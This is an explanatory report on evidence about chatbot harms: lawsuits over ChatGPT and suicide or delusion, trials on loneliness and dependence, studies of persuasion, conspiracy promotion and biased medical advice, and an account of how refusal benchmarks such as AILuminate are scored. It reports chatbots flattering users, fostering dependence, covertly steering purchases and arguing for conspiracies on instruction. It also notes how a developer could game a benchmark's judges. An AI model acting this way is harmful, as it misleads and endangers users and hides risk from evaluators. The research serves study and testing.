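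A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT surrounded him with imagined conspiracies and cast him as a warrior with a divine purpose. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the suit because of a similar one in state court. Seeborg refused in April 2026 and, according to Courthouse News, accused the company of repeatedly misstating the law. This ruling was also about procedure, and his main reason, according to Daily Journal (2026), was "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one.

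### Florida and eight other states

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its main allegation is that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, including self-harm and behavioural addiction (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI had the case moved to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). OpenAI says it wants to work with Florida and other states on policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company.

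Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints share large identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company intended to make users dependent.

A state that sues over deception can focus on what the company knew and what it told the public. Unlike a bereaved family, it may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's breakdown. A state could therefore win even if scientists still don't know whether ChatGPT causes such breakdowns.

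In the most recent ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations under seal, except for one name and passages that explain how to make weapons. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, according to the judge, a central issue in the suits is how ChatGPT responded to a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems. Publication will let outsiders check both sides' descriptions of the conversations against the text. None of these rulings decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's injury.

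### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

Lawsuits start with someone who has come to harm, whereas a randomized trial recruits people who have not yet used the chatbot in the way being tested and assigns them to different conditions. Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial, with four co-authors from OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

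Each participant used one of three versions of the chatbot: text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Each version was paired with three tasks, making nine conditions: talking about any topic, a set personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or a set impersonal one such as how history shaped technology. Questionnaires measured loneliness (from 1 to 4), time with other people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

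Over the month, average loneliness fell very slightly, and so did socialising. The study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because every participant used it. The researchers suggest holidays and the season as possible causes.

The regression coefficients below compare participants' final scores, adjusted for their starting scores. The voice and topic columns also adjust for how long people talked each day.

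| | More daily use | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | Personal topic, compared with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Emotional dependence | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Problematic use | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |

All of these are statistically significant, but the differences between conditions are tiny. Participants' loneliness at the start had a standard deviation of 0.77 points, and the coefficient for the neutral voice is about a twentieth of that, if it is in points on the same scale. The engaging voice had no significant effect on socialising. Conversations on personal topics were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence, which fits poorly with the simple theory that confiding in a chatbot creates dependence on it.

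Adjusting for time also weakens the comparison between voice and text. People with the engaging voice talked for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4, so the version they were given affected how long they talked. The adjustment removes any part of the voice's effect that came through longer conversations, but a company deciding whether to offer a voice would want to know the whole effect.

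The finding that drew the most concern was that people who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, with averages ranging from one minute a day to nearly 28, so on this question the trial provides only correlational evidence, as a two-round survey would.

A companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang et al., 2025), looked at ordinary use. It used automated classifiers to find emotional content in more than three million ChatGPT conversations, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. A small group of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, and very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. An average over all users would therefore reveal little about the people most likely to be affected. The survey has the same weakness as the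 heavy-use finding, since people already inclined to dependence may have become the heavy users.

### Studies of companion chatbots

Most of Fang and colleagues' participants had never used a companion app. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested one and included the comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. It randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games every day for three weeks. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on participants' social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their relationships, but this perception was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

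*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the study. This is evidence against companion chatbots being addictive for everybody, but it doesn't rule out an effect on a few people or a modest average effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least 0.4 standard deviations, which is many times larger than the differences between conditions in the ChatGPT trial.

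Three weeks is also short compared with the months or years some people spend with an AI companion. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for company and how much they confided in them. They also measured wellbeing with a standard questionnaire, the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving.

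Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the analysis adjusted for initial wellbeing and later use (coefficients of −0.03 or −0.04, none significant). The researchers did find indirect links. Intensive users tended to remain intensive users, and people who used chatbots intensively at follow-up spent less time with others in person (−0.17). People who spent more time with others had higher wellbeing (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying these two coefficients gives an indirect association of about −0.02, so a person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would be expected to score about 0.02 standard deviations lower on wellbeing by this route.

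The study measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so it can't establish which changed first. A user who became depressed in the spring might have stopped seeing friends and turned to the chatbot by the summer, and the figures would look the same as if the chatbot use had come first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants missed the second survey, and they may have included the people worst affected. The year-long follow-up improves on a single survey, but the title's claim that companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing "through" lower human interaction could mislead readers into thinking the study demonstrated a cause.

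*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* matched Reddit users who took up companion chatbots with similar users who had not, and compared how each group's writing changed over time. Companion users wrote more about other people and expressed more emotion, but they also wrote more about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Matching only accounts for differences that show up in past posts, so if someone takes up Replika the week after a divorce they have not mentioned on Reddit, the method will attribute the divorce's effects to Replika.

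### Evidence that chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from Therabot, a therapy chatbot that few people have used. A team at Dartmouth College built it, and Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others went on a waiting list.

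After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. The estimated effect of Therabot is the difference, 3.5 points, because some improvement happened without it. The effects were large for a psychological treatment, at about 0.8 standard deviations for both depression and anxiety and 0.6 or more for eating-disorder concerns. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which can make a treatment look better than it would against a self-help book or a friendly phone call.

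Therabot differs from ChatGPT and Replika in ways that probably matter. The Dartmouth team trained it on therapy conversations that experts wrote for that purpose, and a separate system monitored for signs of crisis. Staff read the messages and stepped in 15 times because of concern for a participant's safety and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot and its human supervision together. An unsupervised general chatbot might still help with depression, but showing that would require its own trial, and the developer may change the model several times before the results come out.

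There is also evidence of benefit from general companions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite five studies that link companion chatbots to emotional support, feeling heard or less loneliness, and five that link them to problematic reliance, more loneliness or less offline contact. One of the favourable studies, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. If those 30 people are right, Replika may have saved lives, but their accounts, like the accounts of harm, have no comparison group.

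Accounts of harm are more likely to become public than accounts of benefit. A family whose son died has a reason to sue, and the court file preserves the conversation. Someone whom a chatbot helped through a bad night has nobody to report it to. Counting lawsuits therefore leaves out most of the benefit, as well as any harm that nobody traced to a chatbot.

### Does heavy use cause the harm?

Surveys often find that heavy users are worse off. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* cites one in which intensive use and frequent confiding were associated with lower wellbeing, especially among people with little support offline. Heavy use may lower wellbeing, or lonely people may be more likely to turn to chatbots. Both could also be true, with lonely people turning to chatbots and then becoming lonelier through use.

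Measuring loneliness at the start of a study helps account only for loneliness that already exists. Suppose a woman joins a month-long study in good spirits and her partner leaves in the second week. She has empty evenings, talks to the chatbot for half an hour a night and finishes the month lonely. Even in an analysis that adjusts for her low initial loneliness score, her heavy chatbot use and high final score count as evidence that chatbots make people lonely, though the breakup could explain both.

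Case reports and lawsuits face a different problem, which is coincidence. Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, so finding a chatbot on the phone of someone who died is weak evidence that it contributed. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide in a year. If 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support, as Nguyen and colleagues report, and these users die by suicide at the average rate, about 4,900 of them would die this way each year without any effect from chatbots. People who seek emotional support are probably at higher risk than average, so the true number could well be larger. Use will also become more common. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

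The chatbot's replies are better evidence than the fact that a suicidal boy was using ChatGPT, which could be a coincidence. If ChatGPT romanticised death, coincidence can't explain that. The chat log can establish harmful behaviour and the order of events. To find that the replies caused his death, a court still has to judge whether he would have lived if they had been different, and it has only his case to judge from.

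Different designs deal with different objections:

| Objection | Design that would answer it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people use chatbots more | Assign some people to use a chatbot and others to do something else | Effects that take years to appear |
| Heavy users choose to be heavy users | Assign heavy users at random to cut down or carry on | Distress caused by cutting down |
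| Crises happen to users by chance | Compare the rate of crises among users and similar non-users | Differences between the groups that nobody measured |
| The illness came before the heavy use | Line up dated chat logs with medical records | What would have happened without the chatbot |

Guingrich and Graziano used the first design and found no overall effect over three weeks. None of the trials described here used the second, which would most directly test the claim that heavy use makes people lonely. Economists have done something similar by paying people to leave Facebook for a few weeks. Ethics committees might hesitate to approve taking a companion away from isolated people, but they could allow a gradual reduction that participants are free to stop.

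The third design needs far more people than any of these trials had, because suicide and psychosis are rare. OpenAI's published counts of users who show signs of crisis can't replace it, since they include no comparison with non-users. A health service could identify people admitted with a first episode of mania, match them with similar people who were not admitted, and ask both groups for their chatbot records from the months before. The records would have to predate the first symptoms, because mania itself can cause heavy chatbot use, for example by making people write all night.

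Companies could also help researchers learn whether a model causes harm when they withdraw it. If OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from randomly chosen accounts a month before the rest, researchers could have compared the two groups' sleep, mood and use of crisis services. Because users would not have chosen when to lose the model, the comparison would have tested both the fear that an agreeable model was harming them and the fear that its removal would hurt them.

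## How can chatbot use harm society?

Conversations with chatbots can harm society in two ways. Small effects on individual users may add up, and some effects exist only as patterns across a group, so reading a single conversation would not reveal them.

### Small effects and group effects

A slight bias in chatbots' answers could change the result of a close election. About 10% of people worldwide now use chatbots for news each week, up from 7%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, which summarises a Reuters Institute survey. Suppose ten million people vote in an election between candidates A and B, and the same share of them, one million, use chatbots for news. If the chatbots' answers slightly favour B, and one in a hundred of these users switches from A to B as a result, A loses 10,000 votes and B gains 10,000. If A would otherwise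 have won by 15,000 votes, B wins by 5,000.

In this example, 99% of users vote as they would have anyway. A researcher would struggle to detect the effect, because a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a one-point difference in support. Small effects add up like this only if they mostly favour the same side. If one popular chatbot favoured A and another favoured B, much of the effect would cancel out.

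Unequal treatment is different because it can be seen only by comparing a chatbot's answers to different users. Advising a woman to ask for a salary of $90,000 may be sensible, but it is unequal treatment if the chatbot advises a man with the same job and experience to ask for $100,000.

When chatbots make people's opinions more alike, they can also harm a group while helping its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. If they all follow the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

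A test that grades replies one at a time can't detect these group effects. Its violation rate doesn't depend on who received each bad reply, so a chatbot that gave bad advice to everyone equally often could get the same score as one that gave it only to immigrants. The score also doesn't show how similar the replies are or how many people will read them.

### False information

A language model may repeat a false claim because many pages in its training data contain it, and a chatbot that searches the web may pick up stories that governments have planted online. Sometimes the user supplies the falsehood in the question. Few users check the answer. In the Reuters Institute survey, 4% of people said they always or often clicked through from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines.

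Testers usually ask about claims they know to be false and count how often the chatbot corrects them. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

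Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims in circulation, even after the charity had published articles on them. In an earlier test by public broadcasters, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news. They found a significant problem in almost half and major inaccuracies in a fifth.

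These tests counted different things. The EBU's journalists assessed sourcing and context as well as accuracy, so an answer could fail even if its facts were right. NPR asked only about known falsehoods, so its result can't be used to estimate how much false information people receive in an ordinary week.

The tests also don't measure whether people believe what they read. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on this. In it, 3,996 Americans discussed conspiracy theories they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue either for the theory or against it. With a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The ordinary version was about as persuasive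 as this one in both directions.

Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points and left the fall almost unchanged, at 11.0 points. Some people still moved towards the theory because the model could mislead them with carefully chosen true statements. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would have passed many of these misleading replies.

Newer models differed widely when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can build models that resist this use, but not all have. The researchers corrected the false claims at the end of each session, which brought belief below its starting level, but people misled outside a laboratory may never see such a correction.

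### Political persuasion

A chatbot can also change opinions without saying anything false. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four randomised experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants chatted by text with an AI or a human trying to persuade them, or with an AI discussing a neutral topic, and weren't told which kind of partner they had.

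In the first three experiments, the conversations were about ten British policy proposals. Participants rated their agreement before and after on three scales from 0 to 100, and the outcome measure was the average of the three ratings. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who prepared in advance and competed for cash bonuses, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. In the fourth experiment, canvassers and an AI tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

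| Human persuaders | Outcome | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Championship debaters | Agreement | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | Agreement | 4.1 points |
| Debaters after coaching, against a slowed AI | Agreement | 0.0 points |
| Professional canvassers | Agreement | 5.9 points |
| Professional canvassers | Donation | 14.7 pence |

In the first two experiments, AI moved agreement by an average of 13.9 points compared with the neutral conversation. In the donation experiment, it raised giving by 21.3 pence, while the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

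The speed and length of the AI's replies help to explain the difference. The ordinary AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

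In the first two experiments, the human and AI groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, so audiences can't be relied on to filter out a persuasive chatbot's errors.

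Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on agreement had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the original conversation. In the election example, a lasting effect of two points could matter, but only if enough people had the conversation.

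The setting was also unlike ordinary chatbot use. Participants earned about £12 an hour to discuss a policy with an AI that the experimenters had instructed to persuade them, and they typically stayed for 14 minutes. By contrast, *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5% of users' turns in political conversations involved seeking information, writing or handling documents, tasks that don't in themselves invite an argument.

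A campaign would also have to get voters' attention. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for ten minutes than to watch a 30-second advertisement. This is a good reason to doubt that a party's own chatbot could swing an election. It applies less to a popular general chatbot whose owner gave it a political slant, because that chatbot would already have an audience. No one has tested how much such a slant would change users' opinions over months of ordinary questions.

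### Commercial persuasion

Shopping gives a chatbot a more natural opportunity to persuade, because the user has asked for a recommendation. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep. They randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a reader who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

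| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First among the chatbot's suggestions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the average share of products participants identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Labels made promotion easier to detect but did not significantly reduce its effect. A rule that only requires chatbots to label advertisements might therefore do little to protect buyers.

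The buyers' losses are harder to estimate. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. For most people, the sponsored book may have been about as good as the one they would otherwise have chosen.

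The harm to the market could be larger. If a chatbot can direct most buyers to whichever book has paid promotion, publishers have less reason to compete on quality and authors without a promotion budget lose sales, though no single reader would notice. The experiment didn't measure these effects, but its setting is closer to ordinary use than a paid debate about policy.

### Unequal treatment

The text used to train language models associates groups of people with particular jobs, illnesses and crimes. If a user's name, dialect or passing remark suggests which group they belong to, those associations can affect the reply. Even slightly worse advice can matter to a group if its members keep receiving it when they ask about pay, loans or medical treatment.

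The usual test for bias is a paired prompt. Testers write a question, copy it, and change only the name or group. Because models can give different replies to identical questions, testers repeat each version many times and compare the averages. They also need to check how much replies to the same prompt vary, or they may mistake random variation for bias. Testers can automate this cheaply, but a difference alone doesn't show which reply is better. Some differences are also justified, since age and sex can affect the right medical advice.

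*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case had 32 versions with identical clinical details. One version omitted the patient's social group, and the others named one, such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as high-income. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as physicians considered appropriate.

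Each scan or assessment might look reasonable by itself, so a doctor reading one reply could miss the pattern. But the prompts stated the patient's group outright, and the question was what a clinician should do, so the result doesn't show how a consumer chatbot treats a user whose background it can only guess from a name. It also doesn't show that any hospital followed the recommendations.

### Skills and independent judgement

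People learn partly by struggling with a task, and a chatbot can remove the struggle. But Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* describes research by a scientist named Gilbert, who found that cognitive offloading, which means easing mental effort with an aid such as a notebook or a chatbot, can free the mind for other information. The loss of skill harms society when too few people can still do the work that the chatbot gets wrong. If most accountants can't check a calculation, the same chatbot error could pass through many firms.

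Researchers test for lost skill by letting some people practise with a chatbot and then taking it away. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. During practice, students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher than students without one, but they scored 17% lower in the exam that followed, when no one had a chatbot. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints designed by teachers, scored 127% higher in practice than the students without a chatbot and about the same as them in the exam.

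Students took the exam in the same class session as the practice, so the follow-up lasted less than two hours. The study shows that students learned less from that practice, but not that they lost skills they already had or were still behind a year later. Gilbert told Nautilus that denying people a technology in a long trial would be unethical. That objection seems weaker for a school, which could give a chatbot to half its classes one term before the rest and test all the students before the second half gets it.

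Using the same assistant can also make people's work more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) offered some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly, but the stories resembled each other more than those written without help. Each writer had a reason to accept the ideas, even though readers as a whole got less variety.

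Opinions may converge in a similar way. Amidu's *The Role of AI Chatbots in Facilitating Online Harm* lists an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which people wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of an argument, and their views moved towards that side. If millions of people used assistants that favoured the same side, society could lose some of the independent judgement that protected the 101 voters from a shared mistake. The experiment can't show whether this is happening, because it covered only a single writing session.

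### Can chatbots make the public better informed?

Chatbots can spread conspiracy theories, but they can also reduce belief in them. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist. They recruited people who suspected a conspiracy and had a chatbot argue against it. Belief fell by 7.0 points out of 100 in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment, relative to a control group that discussed an unrelated topic with a chatbot. The chatbot also outperformed a fact sheet by 5.6 and 6.5 points, respectively.

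Evidence is mixed on whether these effects carried over to later events. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had received the debunking were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. About a month after the Kirk experiment, the debunking had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a church in Michigan, though general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

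True corrections may also spread more easily than false claims. In their last experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about the conspiracy theory before and after the conversation. When the model argued against the theory, the share of participants willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When the model argued for the theory, that share rose by much less, except with GPT-5.2, where it fell sharply. Nobody published the posts, so the experiment measured intentions.

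These results are strong evidence that chatbots don't inevitably make the public less well informed. But the researchers had told the chatbots to correct false beliefs, and a company or government could give the opposite instruction. The effect of ordinary use also depends on what people would otherwise have read. Tappin, who worked with Hackenburg on the persuasion experiments, describes studies in which people who consulted a chatbot became more accurate about topics such as crime and vaccines than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the web. Comparisons with material written by experts gave mixed results.

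The European Union's AI Act requires a similar comparison. It prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm by leading people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. According to Tappin, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify whether "otherwise" means without any chatbot, with a different version of the same chatbot, or with another source of information.

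## How is refusal of dangerous requests tested?

Testers send a model requests that it should not fulfil, such as a question about how to make a bomb, and count how often it helps anyway. No one has to get hurt for them to do this. The result mostly describes how the model behaves towards people who want to hurt others or themselves. A test like this would probably not include the bromide case's question about replacing chloride, because the man who asked it didn't mean to do anything dangerous.

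### From a list of hazards to a violation rate

Testers first choose hazard categories, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, and write a rule for each that specifies which responses are allowed and which are forbidden. A typical rule on suicide forbids encouraging it or helping someone to do it, but allows information about it, so that a model can still help a student with an essay on *Hamlet*.

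Next, testers write prompts for each category. They vary the wording and the kind of person who seems to be asking, because a test made up only of blunt demands would miss a model that complies only with polite requests. They send each prompt in a new conversation and save the reply.

The same prompt can get a safe reply one day and a dangerous one the next. If a prompt draws a dangerous reply 2% of the time, a tester who sends it once will probably miss the problem, while one who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. Repeating prompts costs money, though, which testers may prefer to spend on a wider range of prompts.

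To score the replies, a simple program can search them for fixed phrases, people can read them, or an LLM judge can compare them with the written rule. The violation rate is the share of replies that break the rule.

Suppose a model breaks the rule in 12 of 1,000 replies, a violation rate of 1.2%. The prompts are only a sample of those the testers might have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different figure. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

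interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.012 and *n* = 1,000, this becomes (0.0139 ± 0.0070) / 1.0038, which gives an interval of 0.7% to 2.1%. If a second model broke the rule 20 times on a similar set, its interval would be 1.3% to 3.1%. The second model's higher rate could easily be due to chance.

The interval assumes that the prompts are independent. If the testers wrote 100 requests and reworded each one ten times, a model that fails one version will tend to fail the others, so the true uncertainty is larger. The interval also doesn't account for scoring mistakes.

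An overall rate can hide a serious weakness. If the 1,000 prompts cover ten categories equally and all 12 violations concern self-harm, the model fails 12% of the self-harm prompts and none of the rest.

### Refusal phrases and usable help

Early tests often counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and as a violation if it didn't. Researchers commonly scored replies to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests released in 2023, this way. The method takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it can miss refusals that are worded differently and can count harmful replies as refusals if they contain one of the phrases.

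To see why, suppose the forbidden information is a bakery's secret shortbread recipe.

| Reply | Search for refusal phrases | Check for usable help |
|---|---|---|
| Apologises and says it can't share the recipe, then gives it with exact quantities | Safe | Violation |
| Agrees cheerfully, then advises mixing the ingredients and baking them until done | Violation | Safe |
| Explains that the recipe is secret and offers an ordinary one | Violation | Safe |

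The search misses the only reply that reveals the secret. It also penalises the third reply, a safe completion, because it contains none of the listed phrases.

Later tests therefore measured whether the reply gave the user what they wanted. HarmBench, from 2024, included a language model trained to classify whether a reply carried out the harmful request. StrongREJECT, from the same year, also scored how specific and convincing the reply was, so a vague or muddled answer scored low even if the model had not refused.

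It is easier to recognise a refusal than to tell whether an answer gives usable help with something dangerous. Only a chemist may be able to tell whether a list of ingredients would produce a poison, and a judge without that knowledge might flag confident nonsense as dangerous or miss a dangerous hint. Testers also have to decide how much detail is too much, which depends partly on what the user could have found elsewhere.

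### How AILuminate works

AILuminate, a benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, applies this procedure on a much larger scale. MLCommons, a non-profit that brings together companies and universities, developed it with support from the AI Verify Foundation, which makes tools for testing AI. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which has 12 hazard categories in three groups:

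| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Non-physical | Non-violent crimes; hate; privacy; defamation; intellectual property |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice on health, law, money or elections |

A contextual hazard may be acceptable in some products but not others. For example, erotic writing might be a feature of an app for adults but a failure in one for children, so testers can leave that category out.

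For most of the crimes, and for weapons and self-harm, a reply violates the standard if it enables, encourages or endorses the act. The standard lets a model give general information of the kind a search engine would return, unless the user has shown malicious intent. The model may not share obscure knowledge that would help someone commit a crime, or combine public facts into a plan of action. Characters in a story may say things the model may not say to the user, so a fictional bank robber can encourage his accomplice.

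In the specialised advice category, a reply about medicine passes if it carries a disclaimer, and the judges ignore whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that recommended twice the safe dose of painkillers to someone with toothache could pass by adding that they should ask a pharmacist. The rule saves MLCommons from checking thousands of medical and legal claims, but a good score in this category is no evidence that the advice is safe to follow.

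MLCommons hired three main suppliers to write the prompts. It then drew two sets of 12,000 at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can request the practice set, and a tenth of it is public. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for grading. Half the prompts imitate someone who asks for dangerous help directly, and half imitate someone with a basic understanding of AI safety measures. Fifteen volunteers checked whether the prompts were realistic, but each read only 30 to 50, across four languages, so they checked at most 750 prompts.

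A panel of several language models judges each reply. Some are safety models that MLCommons trained further for the benchmark, and others are general models given written instructions. Using a panel reduces the risk that one company's model will favour that company's chatbot. People rate a small share of the replies to check the panel's accuracy. MLCommons doesn't reveal which models it uses, because a developer could use the same models to filter its chatbot and get a perfect score even if the chatbot were still unsafe in some cases.

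The results become a grade on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons explains in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade means the risk appears to be no higher than that of a set of accessible reference models. A chatbot that breaks the rules 200 times in 12,000 replies would look good beside reference models that do so 600 times, but mediocre beside ones that do so 150 times. Buyers can see from relative grades what is achievable, but a chatbot's grade could change simply because MLCommons chose new reference models.

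An overall result also gives every category equal weight, even though users ask about headaches more often than nerve gas. If a chatbot failed 5% of the prompts on specialised advice and none of the others, its overall violation rate would be 0.4%, but the relevant figure for someone who used it only for medical questions would be 5%. Ghosh and colleagues accordingly say they designed their categories to classify content, not to assess the risk of actual harm.

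MLCommons has also published grades for a French edition of version 1.0. Two small models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini Instruct, received a grade of Good. Both date from 2024, so their grades are a poor guide to the chatbots most people use now. Three other models, including a preview of xAI's Grok 3 and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models, qualified but were left out because their makers had prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A company that expects a bad grade has more reason to opt out, so the published grades may make the industry look safer than it is.

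### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report

Developers also run their own tests and publish some of the results in system cards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the main test of disallowed content uses conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. OpenAI introduced these prompts because models had scored close to the maximum on its older ones. The test measures the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which OpenAI's policies allow the model's reply and actions. OpenAI reports that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all its safety evaluations.

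OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are therefore not typical of ordinary use. This choice also complicates comparisons between models, because the prompts target the known weaknesses of older models and may miss those of a new one. A fairer comparison would include prompts chosen without regard to how any model had answered them.

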